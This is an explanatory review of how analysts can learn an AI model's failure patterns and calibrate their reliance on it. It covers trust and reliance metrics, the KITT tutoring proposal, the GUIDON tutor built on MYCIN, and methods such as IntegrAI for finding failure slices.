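# Teaching analysts an AI model's limitations through adaptive dialogue

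## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

An analyst who works with an AI model has to decide case by case whether to accept its output, such as a vehicle marked in a satellite photograph or a network log labelled as an intrusion. Accepting everything would mean accepting the model's mistakes too, but the model saves her no work if she redoes every case herself. She needs some idea of which outputs to check, and a person new to a model rarely has one.

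Some training systems aim to give an analyst calibrated trust in a model. Such a system finds the kinds of case on which the model tends to fail, teaches them to her, lets her ask questions, and adjusts the lesson to what she has understood so far. It would have to teach her how to recognise these cases from what she can see on the screen ("small vehicles under tree cover"), how much less to trust the model on them, and when to accept its output. If the lesson only makes her suspicious, she will lose the benefit of the model in cases where it is right and she is wrong.

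### Trust and reliance

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) reviewed research on how people use automation, and used the term "misuse" for over-reliance on it and "disuse" for neglect of it. They noted that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits.

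Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Here, trust means a person's belief that a model will perform well, which researchers usually measure with ratings. Lee and See would say that the attitude grows out of such beliefs, but the distinction makes little difference to measurement. Reliance is whether the person follows, changes or overrides the model's output. Over-reliance means following wrong output, under-reliance means rejecting right output, and appropriate reliance means following right output and overriding wrong output.

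How much people trust a machine often differs from how much they rely on it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but follow it anyway because the queue is long. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe an early demonstration by Bauhs and Cooke (1994), in which information about an expert system helped calibrate people's confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

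Trust and reliance both depend on a person's mental model, which is their working idea of how an AI model behaves and when it fails. A training system can work only on the mental model, and its designers have to hope that trust and then reliance will follow.

The idea of calibration goes back to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a human supervisor must learn to set her trust to a level that corresponds to the machine's trustworthiness. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in their survey *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, quote her and add the condition that the supervisor decides how much to trust the machine case by case. Their example is a hearing examiner who would grant parole to an inmate when the software recommends refusal. Not everyone includes that condition, and Mehrotra and colleagues found no single accepted definition of appropriate trust. But the condition matters a great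 deal for training, because an analyst needs calibrated trust that rises and falls with the model's actual reliability from case to case as well as on average.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose a model is right on 95% of one half of the cases and 65% of the other half, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A user who trusts it 80% on every case trusts it 15 points too little on the first half and 15 points too much on the second. These errors cancel in the average, so a researcher who asked her only about overall accuracy would call her perfectly calibrated.

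In Lee and See's terms, her trust is calibrated but has no resolution. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability, and resolution is how finely trust distinguishes different levels of capability. They also describe the specificity of trust. Trust can apply to one function of a system or to the whole system, and it can track changes over time or lag behind them. A user with low temporal specificity would keep trusting a model at the old level after an update had made it worse.

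This lack of resolution lowers the user's accuracy. Suppose that, working alone, she gets 75% of the cases right in either half. If she accepts every output, she gets 80% right overall. If she accepts the model's outputs on the strong half and decides for herself on the weak half, she gets 85% right. The five extra points come entirely from telling the halves apart, and she could not have gained them by adjusting her overall level of trust.

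Accuracy figures from testing don't solve the problem. Cancro and colleagues point out that a user who knows a model scored 99% still can't tell whether it is wrong about the case in front of her, or whether that case even resembles the ones in the test. Their survey groups the other information that could help her into seven kinds, including similar past cases, the change in the input that would flip the output, the inputs that most influenced the output, and the model's record on similar cases. A lesson about failure patterns, which are describable groups of cases where a model errs unusually often, is closest to the last of these. In the example, the weak half is one large failure pattern.

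The survey also found that researchers use the same words for different things. For example, two studies defined "confidence" differently, though their findings seemed to agree. One used it to mean the model's past performance and reported that it affected trust, while explanations did not. The other used it to mean how closely the current case resembled the training data and reported that it improved calibration.

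### Ratings and estimates

The simplest measure of trust is a questionnaire on which people rate how much they agree that a system is reliable. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, and 20 of them also collected self-reports, such as ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness. Ratings are easy to collect and record how people feel about a tool, but they are a poor guide to how people use it. A person can rate a system highly mainly because it tends to agree with her.

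*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's self-rated reliance correlated at only 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between them. Even how often people follow the AI doesn't show whether they follow it when they should. After a lesson on a model's failures, a lower self-rating might be the better result, but nobody can judge that from the rating alone.

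Researchers can instead ask users how many out of 100 similar cases the model will get right. The gap is the user's estimate minus the model's actual accuracy, so it is positive when the user trusts the model too much and negative when they trust it too little. This is much better than a rating because the question has a right answer. But the user who estimates 80% everywhere has an overall gap of zero, despite gaps of −15 points on the strong half of cases and +15 on the weak half. Researchers therefore have to ask about each group separately, and someone must already know which groups to ask about. Measured accuracy on a narrow failure pattern may also be imprecise. With 20 test cases and a measured accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 11 points, nearly as large as the 15-point gap. Closing the gap also doesn't prove that anyone behaves differently, as Bauhs and Cooke found.

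### Switching rates

To measure reliance, an experimenter has to know what the person would have done without the model. Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, borrowed a set-up from research on human advisers in which the participant decides alone, sees the advice, and decides again. They keep only the cases in which the first answer differs from the model's, because when the two agree, the experimenter cannot tell whether the participant relied on the model or on her own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases of agreement for the same reason.

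Two rates come out of what remains:

Relative AI reliance = (cases in which she was wrong, the model was right, and she switched to its answer) ÷ (all cases in which she was wrong and the model was right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases in which she was right, the model was wrong, and she kept her answer) ÷ (all cases in which she was right and the model was wrong)

For example, a hypothetical user might give a wrong initial answer in 20 cases where the model is right. If she switches to the model's answer in 15 of them, her relative AI reliance is 15/20 = 0.75. If she is initially right in 10 other cases where the model is wrong, and keeps her answer in 4 of them, her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40.

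The analyst switched to the model's answer in 75% of the disagreements in which the model was right and in 60% of those in which it was wrong. The 15-point difference measures how well she distinguishes good advice from bad. Someone who always switches scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Neither can distinguish good advice from bad, so either score is of little use without the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed influential features, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

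The table fills in the rest of an imaginary set of 100 yes-or-no cases, before and after a lesson on the model's failures.

| Her first answer | Model's answer | Her final answer | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | 15 | 11 | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5 | 9 | under-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 4 | 8 | correct self-reliance |
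| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | 2 | over-reliance |
| right | right | right | 60 | 60 | left out (agreement) |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | 10 | left out (agreement) |

The switching rates leave out the ten cases in the bottom row, where the model confirmed her mistake. This may be the worst outcome for a working analyst, since nothing prompts her to look again. An older method compares only the advice with the final answer, so it counts these cases as over-reliance. By that method, she followed 16 of the model's 20 wrong outputs before the lesson. By the method of Schemmer and colleagues, she followed 6 of 10. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, ten used each method and two used a third, which classes the technology's influence on the decision as beneficial or detrimental. Over-reliance figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

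Calculating the rates also requires a correct answer for every case and enough disagreements. If the denominator is ten cases, one change of mind moves the rate by 0.1. The rates also describe only the tasks and people in the experiment. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices or crowd workers, and few studies followed how reliance develops over time.

### Predicting the model's errors

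The most direct way to test a person's mental model of an AI is to show them new cases and ask whether the AI will get each one right. This is the closest thing a training system has to an exam. The person doesn't need to be skilled at the task or act on anything.

Scoring users by the accuracy of their predictions can give a lower score to someone who better understands the model's limitations. In the earlier example of a model with a strong half and a weak half, a user might see 200 cases, 100 from each. The model makes 5 errors in the strong half and 35 in the weak half. A user who knows nothing about the model and always predicts success is right about 160 cases, or 80%. A user who knows exactly where the model is weak, and predicts failure throughout that half, is right about 95 strong-half cases and 35 weak-half cases, or 65% overall. The second user scores lower because the model is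 right more often than it is wrong even in the weak half.

One fix is to count errors and successes separately. The informed user predicted 35 of the 40 errors but also raised false alarms on 65 of the 160 correct outputs, while the ignorant user predicted no errors. Another fix is to ask for probabilities and average the squared distance between each probability and the outcome (1 if the model was right, 0 if it was wrong), so that a lower score is better. A flat 80% then scores 0.16, and the informed user's answer of 95% for one half and 65% for the other scores about 0.14. This correctly ranks the informed user first, but only by a small margin, even though that user knows all there is to know about the two halves.

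The exam doesn't measure how people use the model's output. A person may predict failures well and still accept the output unchecked at the end of the workday. She may also spot a failure and have no better answer to replace it with.

### Why team accuracy can stay flat

Many studies judge success by the accuracy of the final decisions that the person and the model make together. Sixteen of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported this measure. An employer would care about it, but a person can learn without any change in this accuracy.

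In the table, the user's final answers are right in 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 cases before the lesson and in 60 + 11 + 8 = 79 cases after it. Her overall accuracy did not change because she gained four cases by holding firm when the model was wrong and lost four by refusing its good advice. But her discrimination rose from 15 points to 35, since she now switches in 55% of the disagreements in which the model is right and in 20% of those in which it is wrong. She learned where the model fails, and she also grew warier in general.

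*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this split. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the model's recommendation, and separates this from the person's ability to tell one situation from another. Either can lower accuracy, and the paper measures both losses against a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. The framework can be roughly applied to the invented figures by using a perfect judge in place of the rational decision-maker. Before the lesson, the user followed the model in 21 of the 30 disagreements, when 20 would have been ideal. She lost one case by following it once too often and ten by choosing the wrong occasions. After the lesson, she followed it 13 times, and lost seven cases by following it too seldom and four by choosing the wrong occasions. The total loss is eleven cases both times,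 but she now needs a different lesson, about the model's strengths.

Accuracy can also stay flat for more ordinary reasons. If a model errs on only 3% of cases, an analyst who catches every error can raise accuracy by at most three percentage points. If neither the analyst nor the model can identify small vehicles under trees, knowing about the weakness helps only when she can pass the case to someone else, and an experiment that scores only right and wrong answers doesn't measure that benefit.

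Accuracy can also rise without the user judging advice any better. The user in the table could have gone from 79 to 80 by accepting all advice. A milder form of this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference is well within chance, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong.

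### A proposal to measure readiness

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Min Hun Lee, 2026; not the Lee of Lee and See) argues that evaluators should ask how ready the person and the model are to work together instead of how good the model is. It treats onboarding, the training given before or at the start of work with a particular model, as a learning intervention with measurable results. Almost all the measures it proposes come from an ordinary log of the correct answer, the user's first decision, the model's output, the user's final decision, the user's stated confidence and the times.

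Lee sorts the measures into four families. Outcome measures include the share of avoidable errors, where either the user or the model had the right answer but the final decision was wrong (11 in 100 for the invented user, before and after). Reliance measures include the "reliance slope", the rate at which the user ends up with the model's answer when it is right minus the rate when it is wrong. Safety measures record harm that followed from seeing the advice, near misses in high-risk cases, and how often people reverse or escalate a decision. Most studies lack the fourth family, learning measures, which cover whether the slope improves with training, whether the improvement lasts into the next session, whether it carries over to another task or a new version of the model, and how long a user's reliance takes to stabilise. An adaptive course could use this last measure to end training once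 a person's reliance had stabilised, which would give slower learners more practice.

Some of the definitions need more work. The formula for harm caused by AI is the same as the one for harmful changes of mind in the reliance family, and neither checks whether the model's advice was wrong. The "calibration gap" is riskier. It compares the user's confidence in her final decision with whether that decision was correct, so it doesn't measure the gap between judged and actual model accuracy. It also averages absolute rather than squared differences, which can reward overconfidence. A user who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time gets 0.32, while an equally accurate user who claims complete certainty gets 0.20, and lower is supposed to be better. Squaring the differences would give 0.16 and 0.20, so the calibrated user would get the better score.

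Lee calls the scheme a starting point and does not test it in an experiment. Lee also does not say what score makes a user ready, which is the first thing a training manager would ask.

### An objection to the goal itself

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that the field applies trust calibration to problems it does not suit. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter on the way, slips on wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool matched its reliability, but this explains almost nothing about whether she decided well. She might have waited for the fog to lift, turned back, or asked somebody who knew the trail.

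Benk and Sokol argue that calibration assumes that someone can say which output was correct, that the options and goals are settled, and that the standard is stable, even though advice may change what the user wants. Borrowing from decision theory, they call problems that meet such conditions small-world, and those in which the possible states and outcomes are partly unknowable large-world. Medical, legal and investment decisions are often large-world, and Benk and Sokol say that experimenters reduce them to small-world problems, without saying so, in order to score the answers.

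Benk and Sokol argue that better mathematics, such as the framework of Guo and colleagues, is not enough. They point out that the framework assumes known payoffs and a settled decision problem, so it works only where the difficulty has already been resolved. That seems right, but they also concede that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and much of what a training system would teach an analyst involves such problems. For example, the question of whether an object under the trees is a truck has an answer, which someone can often find out later. Where no such answer exists, nobody can identify a failure pattern, so there would be no lesson whose effect needs measuring.

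Their alternative is also much less developed. They want people and AI tools to work out the goals and options together, and they sketch what they call a rudimentary hierarchy of levels at which a tool might help. They give no way to score whether the process went well, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success.

Their objection is strongest when an analyst moves from one kind of question to the other. She may know precisely how far to trust the model's count of trucks and then use that count to judge whether a unit is about to move. Her training on the count gives her no measured basis for trusting the model on that second question.

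## The tutoring design that places a teacher between analyst and model

*Knowledge-to-Information Translation Training (KITT)* (Thomson and Schoenherr, 2020) presents the fullest published design for a tutor that explains an AI model to its users. Thomson and Schoenherr both worked at the US Military Academy's Army Cyber Institute, and the Army Research Laboratory sponsored the research. They complain that most tools for explaining AI serve the programmers who debug it. In their example, a model that runs a nuclear power plant starts an emergency shutdown. A programmer could write out the model's decision as a tree with hundreds of branches, but the plant's engineer and its manager may each need a different explanation.

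KITT would put an adaptive instructional system between the model and the user. Such a system is teaching software that chooses the next step based on an estimate of what the learner knows. It could run as a separate course or inside the AI tool.

KITT's name is a little misleading because it describes the problem programmers face, which is turning what they want a machine to do ("knowledge") into code ("information"). Most of what KITT offers an analyst concerns the opposite problem, which is making sense of a machine's output in terms the analyst already understands.

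### How the lesson would run

The tutor would first assess what the learner already knows about information science, including the type of model she will be using. Thomson and Schoenherr take this step from scaffolding, an educational idea in which a teacher works out how a pupil sees a problem and then supplies something relevant and new. A test of information science seems the wrong one for an analyst, because a data scientist could pass it easily and still not know that this particular model misses vehicles under trees.

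The tutor would then choose the kind of explanation that suits the learner's goals. A programmer who has to repair a system would learn about causes, starting from the code and the hardware. A clinician or policy analyst who only wants to check that the system works sensibly would get an analogy with something familiar.

As the learner advances, the tutor would give her deeper explanations. It would keep assessing her because her knowledge and goals both change. Thomson and Schoenherr would judge her progress by whether she knows enough for her purposes, rather than against an absolute standard, but they don't say how the tutor would decide what is enough. They say that learners will need more depth over time but also that many users don't need it, so it is unclear whether an ordinary user ever has to move on to learning about causes.

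### Three explanations of one mistake

Thomson and Schoenherr sort explanations into three main kinds, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A causal explanation gives the cause of an event, a functional explanation gives a thing's purpose, and an intentional explanation refers to what an agent wants or believes.

One of their examples of a model error can illustrate all three. A person in a riding outfit is sitting on a chair, and an image model labels the picture as someone riding a horse, because the outfit is the most salient feature in its decision. A tutor might explain this in any of the following ways (the detail about the training photographs is invented):

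- **Causal:** The model chose "riding a horse" because the clothes weighed most in its decision, and nearly everyone dressed like that in its training photographs was on a horse.
- **Functional:** The model chose "riding a horse" because its job is to recognise activities, and it uses clothing to tell them apart.
- **Intentional:** The model chose "riding a horse" because it wanted to find riders and thought that this was one.

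The causal explanation lets an analyst predict other mistakes. The model will probably mislabel other people who wear riding clothes and aren't riding, and it may miss a rider in jeans. From the functional explanation, she learns to watch for clothing but not which clothing. The intentional explanation is the easiest to understand, but it could mislead her. A person who wanted to find riders would look for the horse, so she might assume that the model had seen something like a horse, or had made a careless slip it was unlikely to repeat.

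### Understanding an explanation and believing it

KITT also depends on a distinction between interpretability, explainability and believability. Thomson and Schoenherr define interpretability as understanding a system's output and operations, and explainability as using knowledge of one system to predict another by analogy. Believability means accepting that analogy without understanding its basis.

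In the riding example, a heatmap (a coloured overlay marking the parts of a picture that most affected the model's decision) might show the analyst that the model relied on the jacket. This makes the decision somewhat more interpretable. She has an explanation in KITT's sense if she can predict what the model will do with a photograph of a jockey at dinner, but not if she merely finds the tutor's account believable.

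Thomson and Schoenherr accidentally show that a rule can be easy to understand and still be wrong. As an example of a rule that anyone can read, they write that all irises with petals longer than 2.45 centimetres belong to the species setosa. The rule is backwards, because setosas have the shortest petals of the three species in the well-known iris data set. A reader who knows no botany can easily follow the rule and has no reason to doubt it.

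### Should novices start with what the model "wants"?

Thomson and Schoenherr would start non-experts on intentional explanations, which describe a system in terms of wants and goals. They argue that causal explanations are persuasive for bad reasons. They cite studies in which people found accounts of human behaviour more believable when irrelevant neuroscience was added, and their own experiment, in which vague talk of a "force" had a similar effect. They also argue that everyone already knows how to reason about wants and goals. Once a novice understands what a system is trying to do, she can divide it into functions, much as a psychology student learns about the mind by studying functions such as memory and attention.

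This plan requires learners not to take the talk of wants literally. Thomson and Schoenherr cite research on biology teaching by Tamir and Zohar, who found that 82% of pupils in the tenth and twelfth grades accepted human-like descriptions of living things. Only 29% thought that plants really had intentions, though 62% thought that animals did. Zohar and Ginossar (1998), in *Lifting the taboo regarding teleology and anthropomorphism in biology education*, likewise argue that pupils can accept such wording without reasoning that way. They were arguing against many biology educators, who consider these explanations illegitimate.

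These findings offer only weak support for using the method with AI. Nearly three in ten pupils took the wording literally even for plants, and a model that answers in fluent sentences is surely easier to mistake for something with wishes. The figures also measure what pupils believed, so they don't show that pupils who started with intentional explanations learned the real mechanism faster.

Later work by KITT's authors complicates the argument. Schoenherr and Thomson (2021), in *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations*, asked university students to judge whether short arguments about invented things were logically valid. For example, "Bajes" and "Yulos" came together either because a force bound them or because they liked one another. The table shows how often the students accepted each type of argument in the second experiment, which analysed the answers of 37 students. (The acceptance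 rates for invalid arguments follow from the published accuracy figures.)

| Wording | Accepted valid arguments | Accepted invalid arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic ("force") | 76% | 46% | 30 points |
| Intentional ("like") | 61% | 26% | 35 points |

The students accepted more of the mechanistic arguments, whether or not they were valid. They separated valid from invalid arguments slightly better with the intentional wording, but in the first experiment, with 89 students, overall accuracy was slightly higher with the mechanistic wording. The wording therefore mainly affected how readily students accepted an argument, and neither wording clearly helped them judge whether it was valid. In the second experiment, their average confidence was between 83% and 86% for all four types of argument, even though they were right about only 54% of the invalid mechanistic ones.

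This supports KITT's warning about explanations that merely sound mechanical. It also means novices might reject valid intentional explanations, as these students did with 39% of them. But the experiment did not involve AI, and a single clause about a force is much simpler than a real account of how a model works.

People may also want a different kind of explanation when a model fails. *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024) found in experiments with university students that the kind of explanation people used depended on whether the AI had succeeded or failed. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (Riveiro and Thill, 2022), participants given scenarios about an automated text classifier preferred factual explanations when its output matched their expectations and mechanistic ones when it did not. This preference is relevant to teaching a model's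 limitations because such lessons consist largely of outputs that users don't expect, though it doesn't show which explanations people would learn from.

The biggest problem with intentional explanations is that they encourage the analyst to treat the model as a sensible colleague. A colleague looking for trucks would look harder at a dark patch under the trees and would say so if she was unsure. An image model may do neither, and can label a shadow as a truck with as much confidence as it labels a truck on an open road. Explaining what the model wants is therefore most likely to mislead the analyst in the cases she most needs to learn about.

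Removing the word "wants" from the lesson wouldn't solve this, because people bring their own ideas about behaviour to any explanation. Jacovi, Filippova and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that an explanation's success depends on what the person understands from it as well as on what it contains. A tutor could reasonably start with what the model's makers trained it to do and call that its goal. It should probably switch to explaining causes as soon as the lesson reaches a mistake.

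The functional explanations in between may not always exist. Thomson and Schoenherr concede that a deep neural network may not divide neatly into functions like memory and attention, and that people may have no terms for some of what it does.

### Earlier tutors and explanation tools

The idea of putting a teacher between a person and an AI program goes back to the 1970s. MYCIN was an expert system that diagnosed infections by applying about 450 rules obtained from human experts. It could explain its reasoning when a doctor asked, but Clancey (1979), in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, considered this an inefficient way to learn. A student would have to ask an exhaustive series of questions to discover everything MYCIN had considered, and MYCIN never adjusted its answers to the person asking.

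Clancey therefore built GUIDON, which *Tutoring from MYCIN's Knowledge Base* describes as the first tutor based on a complex expert system. The student played a consulting physician who received a description of a patient, asked for more facts and proposed a diagnosis. GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's.

In one of Clancey's sample sessions, the patient had meningitis and severe burns. The student named three organisms that might be responsible, including *Pseudomonas*. One of MYCIN's rules linked burns to *Pseudomonas*, so GUIDON inferred that she had probably used it. She had not named *E. coli*, which suggested that she had not considered that the patient caught the infection in hospital. GUIDON then asked which facts pointed to the organisms she had missed. It offered plausible answers drawn from MYCIN's rules, so that her choice would reveal what she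 misunderstood. She picked two correct facts and one wrong one, and GUIDON told her what the wrong one indicated.

GUIDON had much of what KITT lacks. It kept a running estimate of what the student knew (a learner model) and a record of the topics she had recently asked about. It also had explicit rules for deciding what to say next. Clancey planned to add a lesson plan for each case but had not yet done so.

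GUIDON, however, taught medicine rather than MYCIN's limitations, and it treated MYCIN's conclusions as the standard that the student should reach. Its learner model represented the student's knowledge as a subset of MYCIN's, so it could not represent a student who knew that MYCIN was wrong. Clancey also restricted the lessons to a library of just over 100 physician-approved cases, partly to prevent students from presenting exotic cases beyond MYCIN's expertise, but a course on MYCIN's limitations would have needed such cases.

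The medical rules in MYCIN were readable, but Clancey and Letsinger report in *NEOMYCIN* that work on GUIDON exposed severe limitations in MYCIN's knowledge base as teaching material. They reorganised it to suit instruction. A tutor for a neural network starts with even less, because the network has no written rules.

Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo (2022) say that early explainable systems like these took little account of what users could absorb. In 2006, researchers described a tool that let soldiers question the simulated forces in a training exercise. Ten years later, DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its explainable AI programme. According to Thomson and Schoenherr, the programme aimed to make algorithms that people could understand, or to derive understandable models from existing opaque ones.

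Thomson and Schoenherr divide methods for explaining AI models into three groups. Some highlight the features that mattered most to a decision, as a heatmap does, some train a simpler model to imitate the opaque one, and some show typical training examples. KITT responds to the problem that users often had to work out for themselves what the highlighted pixels or examples meant. The simpler models can also leave out part of the original model's behaviour. Thomson and Schoenherr cite evidence that limited explanations can lead people to trust a model too much and to wrongly predict what it will do.

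### What KITT leaves out

Thomson and Schoenherr report no experiment, and they appear never to have built KITT. Their later joint papers study how people judge explanations and assign blame. Wang, Karpurapu and Holder describe a simulated workplace for cyber analysts where such a tutor could be tested. The simulation produces artificial network incidents and automatic explanations of the AI's work.

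Anyone who tried to build KITT from the paper would have to invent most of it. The table lists the parts a complete system needs and compares what GUIDON and KITT provide.

| Part | GUIDON | KITT |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the model's failure patterns, with measured error rates | None, since MYCIN set the standard | None |
| Material that teaches each pattern | Medical rules and cases, but nothing on MYCIN's errors | Three kinds of explanation, but no lessons |
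| A dialogue procedure that handles questions and follow-ups | Yes | None |
| A learner model | An estimate of which of MYCIN's rules the student knows | Required but not specified |
| Rules for choosing the next step | Explicit teaching rules | A general plan to start simply and go deeper |
| A way to check that answers about the model are true | A record of the rules MYCIN used | None |
| A test of what the learner gained | Performance on new, difficult medical cases | A suggestion to measure accuracy and retention |

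A builder could adapt several of GUIDON's parts to a new subject, since Clancey deliberately kept the teaching rules separate from the medical knowledge. The list of failure patterns has no precedent in either design, and the builder would have to make a new one for every model and again whenever an update changed where the model fails. Without that list, even an excellent tutor could explain how the model works without telling the analyst which outputs to check.

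## Finding the failures worth teaching

The usual way to list a model's failure patterns is to run the model on cases with known answers, group its errors, describe each group in words, and keep only the groups that would help an analyst. Researchers call the grouping step slice finding. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that people rarely know in advance which groups matter, and that the dataset's categories may not include them.

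### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied this process for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. They propose two numbers for deciding whether a group is worth teaching:

Coverage = (the model's errors in the group) ÷ (all the model's errors)

Error ratio = (the model's errors in the group) ÷ (its correct outputs in the group)

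(The paper's text swaps the labels of the wrong and correct cases, but its formulas are right.)

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 incident reports by type of attack and gets 200 wrong. Ninety of the reports are machine translations, and the model gets 60 of these wrong and 30 right. This pattern has a coverage of 60/200 = 0.30 and an error ratio of 60/30 = 2. An analyst who knows only this pattern would recheck 9% of the reports and catch up to 30% of the model's errors. The table compares this pattern with two less useful ones from the same imaginary test.

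| Pattern | Reports | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0.30 | 2 |
| "Complex" incident | 700 | 160 | 540 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Scanned from a fax | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.04 | undefined |
| All reports | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The "complex" pattern has by far the highest coverage, but it is too broad to act on. The analyst would have to recheck 700 reports and would find errors in 23% of them, compared with 20% if she picked reports at random. She might also disagree with her colleagues about which incidents are complex. The fax pattern is very reliable, but it accounts for few errors and takes up as much of her memory as a pattern that accounts for many.

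Stringham and colleagues leave the thresholds to the people who will use the model. In their own analysis they kept groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong in at least a third of its attempts. They note that in medicine, one error in four might deserve a warning.

A fixed threshold can also select every group. When they applied theirs to GPT-3.5's answers to university and school maths questions, every subject met the threshold, and together the subjects covered 100% of the errors. An analyst could replace all of those lessons with "don't use it for maths". It would make sense to also compare each group's error ratio with the model's overall ratio, since a pattern is only informative if the model does worse on it than elsewhere.

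Neither number reflects the analyst's own ability or what she already believes about the model. A warning about translations helps her little if she can't classify them either, and it wastes her time if she already distrusts the model on them.

### Looking for misplaced reliance

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built IntegrAI, an algorithm that takes the user into account by searching for groups of cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little. One of their tasks was to decide whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light.

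The researchers first estimated how much people relied on a model before any training. Twenty-five participants judged photographs alone and then with the model's help, and the researchers recorded whether they pressed a button to use its answer. For each photograph, the researchers could also work out whether using the model's answer would have been better than ignoring it. They needed photographs that the model had not seen in training, because otherwise they would have overestimated its accuracy.

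The algorithm then places every case in an embedding space, where each case is a long list of numbers and similar cases have similar numbers. For photographs, Mozannar and colleagues used CLIP, a model that puts images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a motorway at night lies close to the words "motorway at night". A region in this space has a centre, a radius, and a set of weights that stretch or squeeze it in different directions. It is also labelled with an instruction for people either to use the model or to ignore it.

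IntegrAI chooses the region and label that would prevent the most mistakes, compared with what people did before. The region has to contain enough cases to be worth learning but not so many that it becomes vague. In one test the limits were 1% and 10% of the data. The designers can also require that the label be the right advice for some minimum share of the cases inside. Once it has a region, the algorithm assumes that people will follow the label there and looks for the next region that would help most. Where regions overlap, the majority label wins, and outside all of them the algorithm assumes that people will carry on as before. (A case is either inside a region or outside it, which makes the best region hard to search for, so the algorithm uses a smooth approximation that it can improve in small steps.)

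In the incident-report example, suppose an analyst can classify 70 of the 90 translated reports correctly on her own. If she currently accepts all the model's answers, she gets 30 right, so the label "ignore the model" would gain her 40 correct answers. If she already ignores the model on translations, the gain is zero, even though coverage and error ratio are the same, and IntegrAI would search for a different failure to teach.

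In the last step, an LLM describes what sets each region apart, using the captions of 15 photographs from inside the region and five from outside. The algorithm then looks for two counterexamples: the case outside the region that best fits the description and the case inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples and asks the LLM to write a new description.

For one region, the LLM's first description was highways at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. It left out that the highways were empty, because captions mention cars but not their absence. A busy city street at night turned up as a counterexample, and two rounds later the description specified an uncongested highway.

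The method did less well in tests than the example suggests. Mozannar and colleagues created artificial regions in which either the model or the person did badly, and checked whether IntegrAI could find them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect recovery, it scored 0.41 on exam questions but only 0.06 and 0.08 on two sets of photographs. None of the three other methods they tried scored higher. In a separate test, the descriptions' similarity to the right answer was 67% without refinement, 66% after five rounds and 68% after ten, with a margin of error of about three points.

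Lessons based on IntegrAI's regions helped people with traffic lights but not with exam questions. Stringham and colleagues wanted to know whether poor patterns were part of the reason.

### Can the methods find patterns that are known to exist?

To test this, they needed failure patterns they already knew about, so they used two sets of questions that people had sorted by topic. MathCAMPS contains 4,900 school maths problems, each linked to one of 49 skills, such as solving linear equations in one variable. MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and they used its maths and health subjects. They counted any skill or subject with an error ratio of at least 0.5 as a known pattern.

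GPT-3.5 had five such patterns among the school maths skills, which covered 37.6% of its errors, and two among the health subjects, which covered 36.7%. Stringham and colleagues then gave four methods the questions without the topic labels and asked another LLM to score how closely the resulting descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). On a sample of descriptions, the LLM's scores differed from a human judge's by only 0.051 points on average. The table summarises the scores across seven combinations of model and question set (six for Mapper Graphs).

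| Method | How it looks for patterns | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Shows GPT-4o all the errors and asks what they have in common | 3.6 | 2.9–4.5 |
| Mapper Graphs | Clusters the cases, then merges neighbouring clusters if this raises coverage × error ratio | 3.2 | 1.7–4.5 |
| D5 | Asks GPT-4o how the errors differ from the correct cases | 3.0 | 2.4–3.4 |
| IntegrAI | Finds regions of error and refines their descriptions | 2.9 | 2.4–3.1 |

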